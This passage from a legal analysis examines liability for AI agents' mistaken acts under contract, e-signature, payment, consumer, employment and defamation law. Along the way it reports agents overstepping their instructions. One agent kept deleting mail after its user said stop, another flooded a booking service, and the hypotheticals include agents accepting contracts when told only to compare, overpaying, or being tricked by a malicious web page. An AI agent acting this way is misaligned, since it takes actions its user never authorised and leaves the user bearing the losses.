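Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the appeals court lifted it on August 4. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On this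 reading, the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity had not.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). California's definition of access is broader, since it includes causing input to a computer, but the judges again concluded that the user was the person responsible. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

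The ruling is narrower than the phrase "a tool, not a person" may suggest, because it concerned only who "accesses" a computer and whether Amazon was likely to win on that point. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort. They didn't decide whether a purchase binds a user who asked the assistant only to look, and the rule of lenity would not help that user in a contract dispute. Ropes & Gray note that the result could also differ if an agent communicated directly with a third party's servers, which could matter for browsers that run on a developer's remote computer.

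The ruling also has a downside for users. In a footnote, the judges preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for users if Perplexity is not responsible. If the user counts as the shopper, the user may also count as the one breaking the shop's rules, which is how Resy treated the customer whose agent flooded it with requests.

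Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, start from delegation and, like Zhang and Xu, see an agent as exercising an entitlement that the user already has. They conclude that a user who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. They are proposing new rules about access to services, and their proposal doesn't settle who bears the loss when the agent orders the wrong thing.

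### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. People and companies sued over an AI system they built, altered or used can no longer defend themselves by blaming the system, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains. "Used" can cover an individual with an AI personal assistant as well as a company.

The law, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, and a defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or point to another person's fault. If an AI agent published a false accusation under a user's name, the user couldn't escape a lawsuit with that defence alone, but could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law also does not determine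 whether a contract exists.

Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson took a similar position on businesses in September 2026. He said companies remain responsible when they give software the power to act, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

A U.S. federal court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company itself had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. As a company, Workday can hold rights and owe duties, so the ruling required no change to the Restatement's definition of an agent.

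### Facts that no court has yet considered

The legal rules rest on the reasoning that a person who creates a misleading appearance, or knowingly leaves one uncorrected, has a weaker claim to protection than someone who reasonably relied on it. We can't predict from doctrine how a judge will apply that reasoning to new facts, and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

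How revocation applies to AI agents is uncertain. A human agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has withdrawn it. Summer Yue told her AI agent to stop, and it continued deleting mail. A human assistant's authority would clearly have ended when her message arrived. It is much less clear what "notice" means for software that may have lost an instruction when the harness shortened its conversation. On the instrument view, the question may not arise.

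What counts as a "reasonable" belief could also change as agents become more common. An employer who receives a resignation from an employee's own email address has so far had good reason to believe that the employee meant it. If most employees used assistants that could send mail, and these assistants were known to send drafts by mistake, a judge might expect the employer to call the employee before hiring a replacement. An employer who didn't call would then have a weaker case for holding the employee to the resignation.

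## What e-signature law says about a machine's assent

Agency law developed around human assistants, but American lawmakers have had rules for contracts made by software since the 1990s. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. In 2000, Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, which does much the same thing nationally, though UETA generally takes precedence in states that have adopted it.

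Under UETA's basic rule, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because it is electronic. Ordinary contract law still determines whether two parties agreed and whether a mistake releases one of them, because UETA, as its drafters stressed, is not a general contracting statute. But it has a few rules about software, and the drafters' official comments apply them to examples.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

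UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to an electronic record independently, at least partly without an individual's review. An online bookshop's ordering system qualifies, and an AI agent that accepts an internet plan almost certainly does too. Despite the name, the drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it, much as the Restatement does.

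The drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions. They also foresaw software that might learn from experience and devise new instructions, and wrote in the comment that courts could then interpret the definition "accordingly". That gives a judge some room to treat a language model differently from a bookshop's ordering system, but the comment includes no guidance on how to do so.

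Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the user's AI agent accepts the $60-a-month plan on a website that takes orders automatically, the user can't get out of the contract just because no human saw the terms.

A contract still needs some intention behind it, which the drafters wrote comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Their example was a carmaker whose computer orders parts when it receives certain stock information. The carmaker both sets the limits and uses the machine. Proskauer points out that with a consumer AI agent, one company programs the agent and someone else uses it, and their intentions may differ. For instance, a developer might program its agent to favour a partner's shop.

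A user who typed "compare these plans" could argue that using the machine this way shows no intention to accept anything. The provider could reply that the user chose to connect software that could accept contracts. The provider probably has the better argument, because contract law usually judges agreement by what the other side could reasonably see, and the provider saw an ordinary acceptance.

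An approval gate changes this analysis. Because an individual reviews the acceptance, the user's side of the deal is no longer automated, and the user's own approval supplies the intention.

### Whose act it was

Section 9 covers attribution, the legal step of treating an electronic act as a particular person's. A record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the other side can prove this in any manner. Under the comments, acts by a person's electronic agent count as that person's acts, so a purchase order can't be attributed to the machine, and a user who says their agent placed it is admitting that the order is theirs.

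The comments give three examples of orders attributable to a person: the person types their own name, an employee with authority types it for them, or a computer programmed to reorder stock within certain parameters issues the order. None of the examples involves an employee who lacks authority or a computer that goes outside its parameters, as an agent does when its user tells it only to compare and it does more than that.

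A password or security code can help attribute an order to the account holder, but it creates no legal presumption. The account holder can still argue that a hacker placed the order. A purchase is harder to attribute when a malicious web page tricks the user's agent into making it, because an outsider chose the purchase but the user's own tool carried it out.

Even when a record is attributable to the user, its meaning depends on the context and on any agreement between the parties. For example, a resignation email attributable to the user might still not amount to a resignation if it has "[insert last day]" where the date should be.

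Under E-SIGN (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h)), a contract may not be denied effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, "so long as" their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision gives no test for attribution, and Proskauer concludes that the parties have to look to the terms of service or general contract law. This matters most in New York, whose own e-signature statute doesn't mention electronic agents.

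Section 15 of UETA also defines when a message is sent and received. An email to someone outside the user's organisation is sent once it enters a system beyond the control of the sender and of anyone sending it on the sender's behalf. It is received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has read it. An "undo send" button that delays the message for a few seconds therefore acts before the resignation has legally been sent. The drafters compared pulling a message back after delivery to removing a letter from somebody's mailbox, but declined to say what happens in that case.

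### The right to undo a mistake

Section 10 contains a rule for people who make mistakes when dealing with machines. An individual can avoid the effect of an error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must also meet several conditions:

- promptly notify the other side of the error and say that they did not intend to be bound
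- take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroy it if the other side asks for that
- not have used it or received any benefit or value from it.

Suppose the user is choosing an internet plan without an AI agent. They click on the 12-month plan by mistake instead of the monthly one, and the website signs them up at once. If they notice on Saturday, write to the provider that day and send back the unopened router, they can probably get out of the contract. They lose this right if they spend the weekend watching films over the new connection, because they have then benefited from the contract. They never have this right if the website showed them the price and term and asked them to confirm.

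The drafters wanted companies to add such confirmation screens. They explained that two people dealing with each other are more likely to catch an error before anyone relies on it, whereas an automated seller may already have shipped the goods. The seller's contract terms can't remove the right. But the right is useless for some purchases, such as access to information, because the buyer has already received the benefit, the drafters wrote, even if they return the file.

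### When the user's own agent makes the mistake

Some commentators believe this rule also protects people from their own AI agents. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, published by Stanford Law School, imagine an assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10(2) as letting the customer reverse the purchase if the assistant offered no way to prevent or correct the error. They add that a developer's disclaimer wouldn't defeat the rule, because the parties can't contract out of it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* similarly reads the rule as letting people avoid an agent's transactions if they had no way to prevent or correct the error, "even if the user made the error".

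The wording is against them. The error must be one "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* uses exactly the same phrase. The mug buyer made no error, and the assistant was the buyer's own. The official comment removes most of the remaining doubt, since it limits the rule to human error and calls an electronic agent's mistake a "system error", to which other rules apply.

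The argument that the assistant belongs to "another person", namely the company that developed it, supports the broader reading only when the seller also supplies the assistant. The rule requires the individual to notify that same person and return what they received from them, and the mugs came from a shop. Section 10(2) applies quite naturally when a customer mistypes a quantity while talking to a shop's own chatbot.

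The drafters also considered a case in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer changes the order to 1,000. They called this a "change" and gave the buyer no automatic way to get out of the order.

Section 10(1) may help the user more, because it covers machine errors as well as human ones. If both sides agreed to a security procedure for detecting errors, and only one followed it, that side can avoid an erroneous record that the other would have caught by following the procedure too. UETA's definition of a security procedure includes calling the customer back. If the internet provider had agreed to phone before starting any 12-month plan and didn't, the user could argue that this rule applies. The provider might answer that there was no error in transmission, which is all that section 10 addresses, because the acceptance arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

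That leaves the general law of mistake, which is unlikely to help the internet customer because the provider had no reason to suspect an error. It could help when the other party does have a reason. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. A note to the hotel mentioning the Texas conference might give it reason to know of the mistake. Proskauer gives the example of a request for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food that becomes an order for 101 two-packs, which a pet shop might question.

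Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that these questions are largely untested. *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems*, from the Stanford Law School project that Greenwood leads, presents as a hypothesis that UETA and E-SIGN can "easily be leveraged" to address many of the problems that AI agents raise. The statutes establish that an agent's contract can be valid, but they do much less for a user who wants to be released from one. Both groups of commentators recommend that agents show users a purchase before completing it, which is good advice even though section 10(2) doesn't give the reason for it.

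### When both sides are programs

The law of mistake depends on what people knew, so it is hard to apply when the people involved were asleep or doing something else at the time. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its system off from outside market prices. The system then began closing some customers' positions, which forced them to buy ether at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program had a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for when it lacked the data to calculate one. The trades went through at that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

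Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken and B2C2 should be treated as knowing it. The majority reasoned that because these programs were deterministic, always producing the same result from the same inputs, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2, not to exploit buyers he knew would be mistaken. The majority also thought that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

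One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that the price was a mistake.

The majority's test would make it hard for the internet customer to show that the provider knew of the mistake, because whoever programmed the ordering page probably never thought about AI agents that misread instructions. But the test covers knowledge up to the moment of contract, so a provider could be in a weaker position if it had learned that agents often pick its 12-month plan by accident and left the page unchanged.

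The test doesn't work well for an AI agent's own knowledge. Suppose the provider mistakenly lists the plan at 60 cents a month and the user's agent accepts. No programmer at the agent's developer has thought about that plan, and the user hasn't seen the price, but the agent's log might contain the sentence "this price looks like an error". *Quoine* doesn't establish whether that sentence would count as the user's knowledge.

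### Signatures and who holds the key

Under both UETA and E-SIGN, a person signs electronically by attaching a sound, symbol or process to a record "with the intent to sign". Typing a name at the end of an email or clicking "I agree" can be enough, but the same act may not count if the person didn't intend to sign. UETA's drafters noted that someone can use a private key, the secret code behind a digital signature, just to access a system, without intending to sign anything.

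When an AI agent clicks "I agree", the intention to agree has to come from the user. Someone who types "sign the lease I read this morning" has plainly formed that intention, but a user who asked for a comparison has not, on the most natural reading of the instruction.

Most everyday contracts don't need a signature, so this often makes no difference. It could matter for the 12-month internet plan, which seems to fall under California's requirement that longer agreements be in writing and signed. The user could argue that the agent's click was not their signature. This argument wouldn't depend on the error rule, but it is untested. A provider would reply that the user adopted the agent's clicks in advance by letting it act in the account.

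The European Union's eIDAS Regulation is stricter about control. It recognises simple electronic signatures, but an "advanced" one must be created with data that the signatory can use, with a high level of confidence, under their sole control. It must also be uniquely linked to the signatory, able to identify them, and connected to the document so that later changes are detectable. A "qualified" signature is an advanced one that also requires a certified device and a certificate from an approved provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

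A company can store the signing key on its own servers without breaking this rule, provided that only the signatory can activate it, for instance with a code on their phone. If the user gives an AI agent that code, the user is no longer the only one who can activate the key. Because the agent may sign when the user doesn't want it to, it is hard to accept the argument that the user still has sole control and the agent is only a tool, like a pen.

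If the user doesn't keep control of the signing key, the signature may lose its advanced or qualified status, although a court can't reject it solely for that reason. The recipient wouldn't notice, because verifying the signature confirms which key was used but not who used it. The user would have to prove that the agent had signed, which would mean admitting to having handed over the code.

Under eIDAS, an organisation can use an electronic seal, which has to be under its control but does not have to be under its sole control, so an automated system can apply one. A signatory has to be a natural person, and eIDAS has no equivalent for an individual who wants software to sign for them.

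### Acts outside the general rule

Both statutes exempt some acts from the rule that an electronic record is as good as a paper one. UETA excludes wills and the trusts they create, along with most of the Uniform Commercial Code (the model law on commercial dealings), including its rules on checks and certain fund transfers. The drafters explained that payment systems involve many parties beyond the buyer and seller. UETA can therefore cover an agent's decision to buy something for $500, while other law governs the payment.

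E-SIGN, in section 7003, has a longer list. Besides wills and most of the Uniform Commercial Code, it excludes:

- adoption, divorce and other matters of family law
- court orders, notices and official court documents
- notices that a utility is cutting off water, heat or power
- notices of default, repossession, foreclosure or eviction involving a person's main home
- notices cancelling health or life insurance
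- recalls of products that endanger health or safety
- documents that must travel with hazardous materials.

Wills and family matters resemble the acts that agency law treats as too personal for a general instruction. The notices are excluded to protect the people who receive them, since someone who misses an email about an eviction could lose their home. The exclusion also helps people whose AI agents manage their inboxes, because the agent can't archive a paper letter. Most other electronic notices aren't excluded, and under UETA they count as received even if the agent files them before the user looks.

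Another law can still allow the electronic version of an excluded document. Pennsylvania's legislature has been considering a bill on electronic wills, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). UETA applies only to dealings between people in business, commerce or government, so a public post about a film would usually fall outside it.

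UETA's drafters considered excluding consumer contracts, land sales and powers of attorney, but chose instead to preserve any extra steps that other laws require. If a consumer statute requires separate initials beside a harsh term, the customer can initial electronically but can't skip the step. The drafters explained that these requirements stop companies from slipping terms past "the unsuspecting consumer". An AI agent that fills in every set of initials formally satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. Notarization is a stronger safeguard because the person must appear before the notary. In the drafters' example, the notary has to be in the room with the buyer and check their identity, though many states now let people appear by video.

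### Newer models

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, with AI systems in mind. Countries can enact it as they see fit. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

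The most useful addition in the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting is a rule on unexpected actions. The action remains the user's, but the other party can't rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. UETA has no comparable rule for AI errors.

The rule would help the buyer of 101 two-packs of dog food more than the internet customer, because the internet customer's provider saw nothing odd. The first condition may also become harder to meet as agents' failures to follow instructions get more publicity, since users will find it harder to call such a failure unexpected. Stern and Greenwood ask whether the risk is so well known that customers accept it just by using agents.

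The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, published model rules in 2025 on the use of digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules treat contracts made by the assistant as the consumer's own but preserve the consumer's usual legal protections. They also require the assistant's supplier, among other things, to let consumers limit what the assistant does and to disclose conflicts of interest.

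Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that the European Commission was weighing whether to use the UN model law or softer tools, such as voluntary contract terms. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, describes the main provision, Article 26. When consumers first use an agent that can make contracts, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none, and they could change this choice at any time. If the supplier receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer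 chose. Article 26 exempts financial services.

The proposal would write an approval step into law but mostly let the consumer decide when to use it. A person who chose to have no confirmations on the first day could find months later that the agent had accepted a 12-month contract. If an agent ignored the setting, its supplier would be at fault, but the internet provider might have done nothing wrong and still expect to be paid.

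The proposed rules are also some way from taking effect. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on them, and they would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The Uniform Law Commission is the US body that wrote UETA. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced work on pets in divorces, fraudulent property deeds and the acceptance of cash, among other subjects, but nothing on AI agents. A joint project on fraudulent checks and wire transfers comes closest, since it concerns who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. The commission's *Study Committees* page lists one group on artificial intelligence, which deals with its use by state governments. None of the acts that Stradley Ronon lists from the commission's July meeting concerned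 AI agents either.

Congress could act first. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and duties like those of a fiduciary, who is legally bound to put another person's interests first. Such duties might give users a claim against a developer whose agent overstepped, but they wouldn't necessarily release anyone from the contract the agent had accepted.

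## Which acts the law allows a person to take back

The rules on forming contracts seldom release a user from what an AI agent has agreed to, but other laws let people take back certain acts for reasons unrelated to software. A shopper in Paris can return a desk bought online because they dislike the colour, and an American can dispute a credit card charge for goods that never came. Whether these rights help after an agent's mistake depends mostly on what the agent did and how it paid, and much less on the user's instructions.

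### Getting $500 back

The easiest way to recover $500 from a shop is to return the goods under the shop's policy. If the shop refuses, the user has to turn to a bank or card issuer, whose duties depend on how the user paid.

In the United States, Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Cardholders can also dispute billing errors, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer has two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight such disputes. Visa and Mastercard have separate rules for chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. But the user has little to dispute if the shop delivered exactly what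 the agent ordered.

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of noticing owes at most $50 for unauthorised transfers. After that the limit rises to $500, and if the customer doesn't report the problem within 60 days of the statement, there is no limit for later transfers. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that the rule deliberately makes banks bear losses from stolen cards. Regulation E has no equivalent of the credit card rule on goods that never arrived, so debit card users have to rely on the card network in those cases.

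Wires are harder to recall. Regulation E generally excludes them, and Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a sender cancel a wire without the bank's agreement only until the bank accepts the order, usually by sending it on. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the wire, the sender can cancel only if the order was unauthorised or contained certain mistakes, such as paying twice.

Instant payment systems, such as the Federal Reserve's FedNow, deliver money within seconds, and the payment is then final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can refuse. Regulation E still applies to consumers' instant payments, so a bank may have to reimburse a customer for an unauthorised payment even if it can't recover the money.

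No bank can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer from the user's own wallet. Only the recipient can return the coins, and the user may know the recipient only by a wallet address.

### Why an agent's payment may count as authorised

Most of these protections depend on the word "unauthorised", which is narrower in payment law than in ordinary speech. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card or code to someone else, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable even if that person spends more than the consumer allowed. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account.

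Suppose a user gives an agent their banking login to pay a $50 electricity bill, and the agent sends $500 to a stranger. The login probably counts as an "access device". Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* notes that the term covers anything customers can use to get into their accounts and move money, not just cards. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), it is largely settled that a user who gives out credentials, to a human or an AI, is responsible for what follows unless the bank knew that the user had withdrawn permission or broke its own security procedures.

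The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, is less certain and writes in its white paper that it is unclear how existing consumer protections apply to agent payments. Chargeflow also considers it an open question whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under the commentary.

The user probably loses whether the agent counts as a person or only as a tool. If it counts as a person, then under the commentary the user is liable for its overspending. If it is only a tool, the user started the transfer, and no other person was involved. The user has a better argument if someone used a malicious web page to trick the agent into paying, because an outsider with no authority then arguably started the transfer.

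Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that Regulation E also lets customers report an "incorrect" transfer. A user might argue that a transfer of $500 instead of $50 is incorrect, but the bank would reply that it carried out the order it received.

Credit card rules may not protect users much better. Under Regulation Z, use of a card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit from the use. A merchant could argue that a user who saved a card for an agent gave the agent at least apparent authority, and a user who keeps the goods has benefited from the purchase.

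A user who wants to stop an agent from paying should tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent. Under the commentary, the user's liability ends only when the bank receives notice, and changing a setting in the agent's app doesn't notify the bank.

### How banks, card networks and regulators responded in 2026

Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider", according to Chargeflow. They also require the agent to use only criteria that the cardholder has set, but create no new dispute procedure if the agent uses others. The rules can't remove the cardholder's rights under Regulation Z, though they may make a bank less willing to believe that a purchase was unauthorised. Mastercard's published rules for agent payments don't address liability.

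Some banks have tried to settle the question in their terms and conditions. *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts. Customers can't sign away their rights under the federal statute behind Regulation E, so these terms would matter most for payments that the regulation doesn't protect, including those that already count as authorised.

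In November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). That rule would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the mistake, but it was one official's opinion at a conference, and a user would still have to make a claim against the provider. Goodwin also sees the real risk in disputes between users and the platforms that start payments for them.

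In November, Chargeflow found no guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulations E and Z. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked the bureau in March to ensure that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed. In Britain, the Treasury consulted on whether its rules on consent and liability should change for agent payments. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

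### Purchases and contracts

The Consumer Rights Directive gives European consumers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases and other distance contracts without giving a reason (European Union, 2022, consolidated text). For goods, the period starts on delivery. For services such as an internet plan, it starts when the contract is made, so a user whose agent first mentions the plan on day 15 has lost the right to withdraw. If the seller never explained the right, though, the consumer gets up to 12 more months.

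A seller must refund the price and standard delivery charge within 14 days of being told that the consumer is withdrawing, but can hold the refund until the goods or proof of postage arrives. The consumer usually pays to send the goods back. If a service has already begun at the consumer's express request, the consumer pays for the part they have received. Someone who withdraws from a €60-a-month internet plan after ten days of service would owe about €20.

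An agent can reduce these rights by ticking boxes. If it ticks "start my service now", the user may have to pay for the days of service before they withdraw. If it accepts immediate access to a film and acknowledges that this ends the right to withdraw, the user may lose that right. A user who wants to keep the right to withdraw could tell the agent never to ask for an immediate start.

The directive also requires the order button to read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the consumer isn't bound. A user whose agent accepted a paid plan by pressing "Continue" could rely on this rule without proving what they had told the agent to do. An agent could also easily treat any button with the required label as a reason to stop and ask the user.

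Since 19 June 2026, sellers who make contracts through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal function on that site or app. The function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or a clear equivalent and stay available throughout the withdrawal period, according to Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023). Consumers can still withdraw by form or email, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*.

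The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which introduced the withdrawal function, requires sellers to ask for confirmation to prevent accidental withdrawals. An agent with access to the account could presumably press both the withdrawal and confirmation buttons, so it could easily correct its own mistake or cancel a contract the user wanted. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes the legal scholar Busch's proposals for standard software channels for purchases, cancellations and withdrawals, with built-in signals of the consumer's consent.

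The right has many exceptions. It doesn't cover custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly or purchases at public auctions. It also doesn't cover hotel rooms, car rentals, catering or leisure services booked for a specific date, and the directive largely excludes passenger transport. These exceptions protect sellers who can't easily resell what the consumer returns, but they also cover much of what people ask agents to book. Even in Europe, the right would probably not have applied to Jason Yeh's restaurant table, the cancelled flight or the gym class.

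American shoppers have no general right to cancel a purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, but only for sales made at places such as the buyer's home or a hotel where the seller has set up temporarily. It excludes sales made entirely online, by mail or by phone, so it would almost never cover a purchase by an AI agent. Many states set cancellation periods for particular contracts, such as gym memberships and timeshares. Otherwise, a user whose agent accepted a 12-month internet plan has to rely on the provider's terms, which may include a fee for leaving early. The error rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is unlikely to help, since it covers the user's own mistakes.

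A withdrawal right also helps only people who notice the contract before the right expires. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the EU's latest consumer proposal for leaving too much work to users. An agent could do some of that work by promptly telling users about the contracts it makes for them.

### Resignations

An employee who has given notice generally needs the employer's agreement to withdraw it. *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023) is the leading British case on when words of resignation take effect.

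On 19 February 2020, Mr Omar resigned during an argument with his line manager. She told him to calm down and said she couldn't accept the resignation (Personnel Today). He later agreed to confirm it in writing, but on 23 February he wrote to take it back instead, saying that he had spoken in the heat of the moment. His employer refused and treated him as having given a month's notice (Hadfield, 2023, *When is a resignation not a resignation*). A tribunal rejected his claim of unfair dismissal, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the case back for another hearing because the first tribunal had left important facts unresolved (UK Labour Law Blog, 2024).

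In its judgment, published by The National Archives, the appeal tribunal reviewed decades of cases and set out how to decide such disputes. The words must amount to a resignation, and it must have appeared to a reasonable person in the employer's position that the employee "really intended" to resign. Private intentions don't count, but what the employee says soon afterwards can be evidence of what they meant at the time. A later change of mind makes no difference unless the employer accepts it.

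Older cases discussed in the judgment show how strict this can be. In *Denham*, an employee who gave his supervisor a resignation letter had resigned, even though he changed his mind before the personnel department read it. In *Willoughby*, a company couldn't take back a letter ending a woman's employment, even though a manager had sent it because he wrongly expected her to become self-employed.

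These cases make it hard for a user who told an agent to send a resignation, then regretted it an hour later, to take it back. A user who asked only for a draft has a better argument, because they never decided to resign. The manager in *Willoughby* intended to end the employment, though he misunderstood what the employee wanted. The Court of Appeal there described the chance to explain as a way for the employee or employer to show that "his mind was not in tune with his words".

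But the employer sees only the email, which looks like any other from the employee's own address. According to the judgment, a written notice usually suggests thought and care. The user's chances improve if the employer knows that the employee uses an AI assistant, or if the email is out of character or contains an unfilled placeholder. An immediate phone call saying "my assistant sent that, and I only asked for a draft" would also be useful evidence, but the same call three weeks later would look more like a change of mind.

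The user could also argue that the email wasn't their notice at all, just as a resignation a colleague sent from their unlocked computer as a joke wouldn't count once the facts came out. The employer would answer that the colleague is another person, whereas the assistant is the employee's own tool, and courts have tended to attribute a tool's acts to its user. *Omar* doesn't settle this, because nobody doubted that Mr Omar had spoken the words himself. The argument about real intention seems safer for the user, since it doesn't require a court to decide what an AI agent is.

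In the United States, most private employees work "at will", meaning that either side can end the job at any time for almost any lawful reason. The employer can usually refuse to let an employee withdraw a resignation. Even if a court decided that the email was never a resignation, the employer could often dismiss the employee the next day. Whether the employee resigned or was dismissed still matters for unemployment benefits, because people who quit without good cause usually don't receive them. Federal civil servants have more protection. Under section 715.202 of the federal personnel regulations, an agency needs a valid reason, such as having hired a replacement, to refuse a withdrawal requested before the resignation takes effect.

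### Posts and disclosures

A user can usually delete a public post without asking anyone except the platform. This removes the original but not screenshots, quotations or emails that contain the text.

Data protection law covers some of those copies. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase personal data about them, and it normally has a month to respond. An organisation that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing it that the person has asked for its erasure. But the right has an exception for freedom of expression, which can protect a newspaper that quoted the post. The regulation also doesn't apply to purely personal activity, so a former friend can keep a screenshot.

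Some disclosures have legal effects that deletion can't undo. If an agent posts an unpatented invention online, the inventor generally has a year to apply for a patent in the United States but may already have lost the chance to get one in Europe. A company's trade secret can lose its protection once competitors have read it. A leaked password is much easier to deal with because the user can change it.

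A false post about another person can also lead to a defamation claim. In the United States, a private person who sues normally has to show that the speaker was at least negligent, while a public figure has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A user who approved the post is in much the same position as one who wrote it. A user who never saw it can deny knowing that it was false, but letting an agent post about named people without review might itself be negligent. In California, the user can't defend the claim by saying that the AI acted on its own.

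English law is harsher on the user because a claimant doesn't have to prove the speaker was careless about the truth, though the post must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In either country, a user who discovers the post and leaves it up strengthens the claim.

A retraction can reduce what the user owes for a defamatory post, though it doesn't erase the post. Under England's Defamation Act 1996, a person can offer to publish a correction and apology and pay compensation. If the other side accepts, the claim ends. Some American states, including Texas, limit punitive damages after a timely correction. A correction works best if it reaches the people who saw the original, which is difficult if strangers have shared screenshots.

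### The remedies compared

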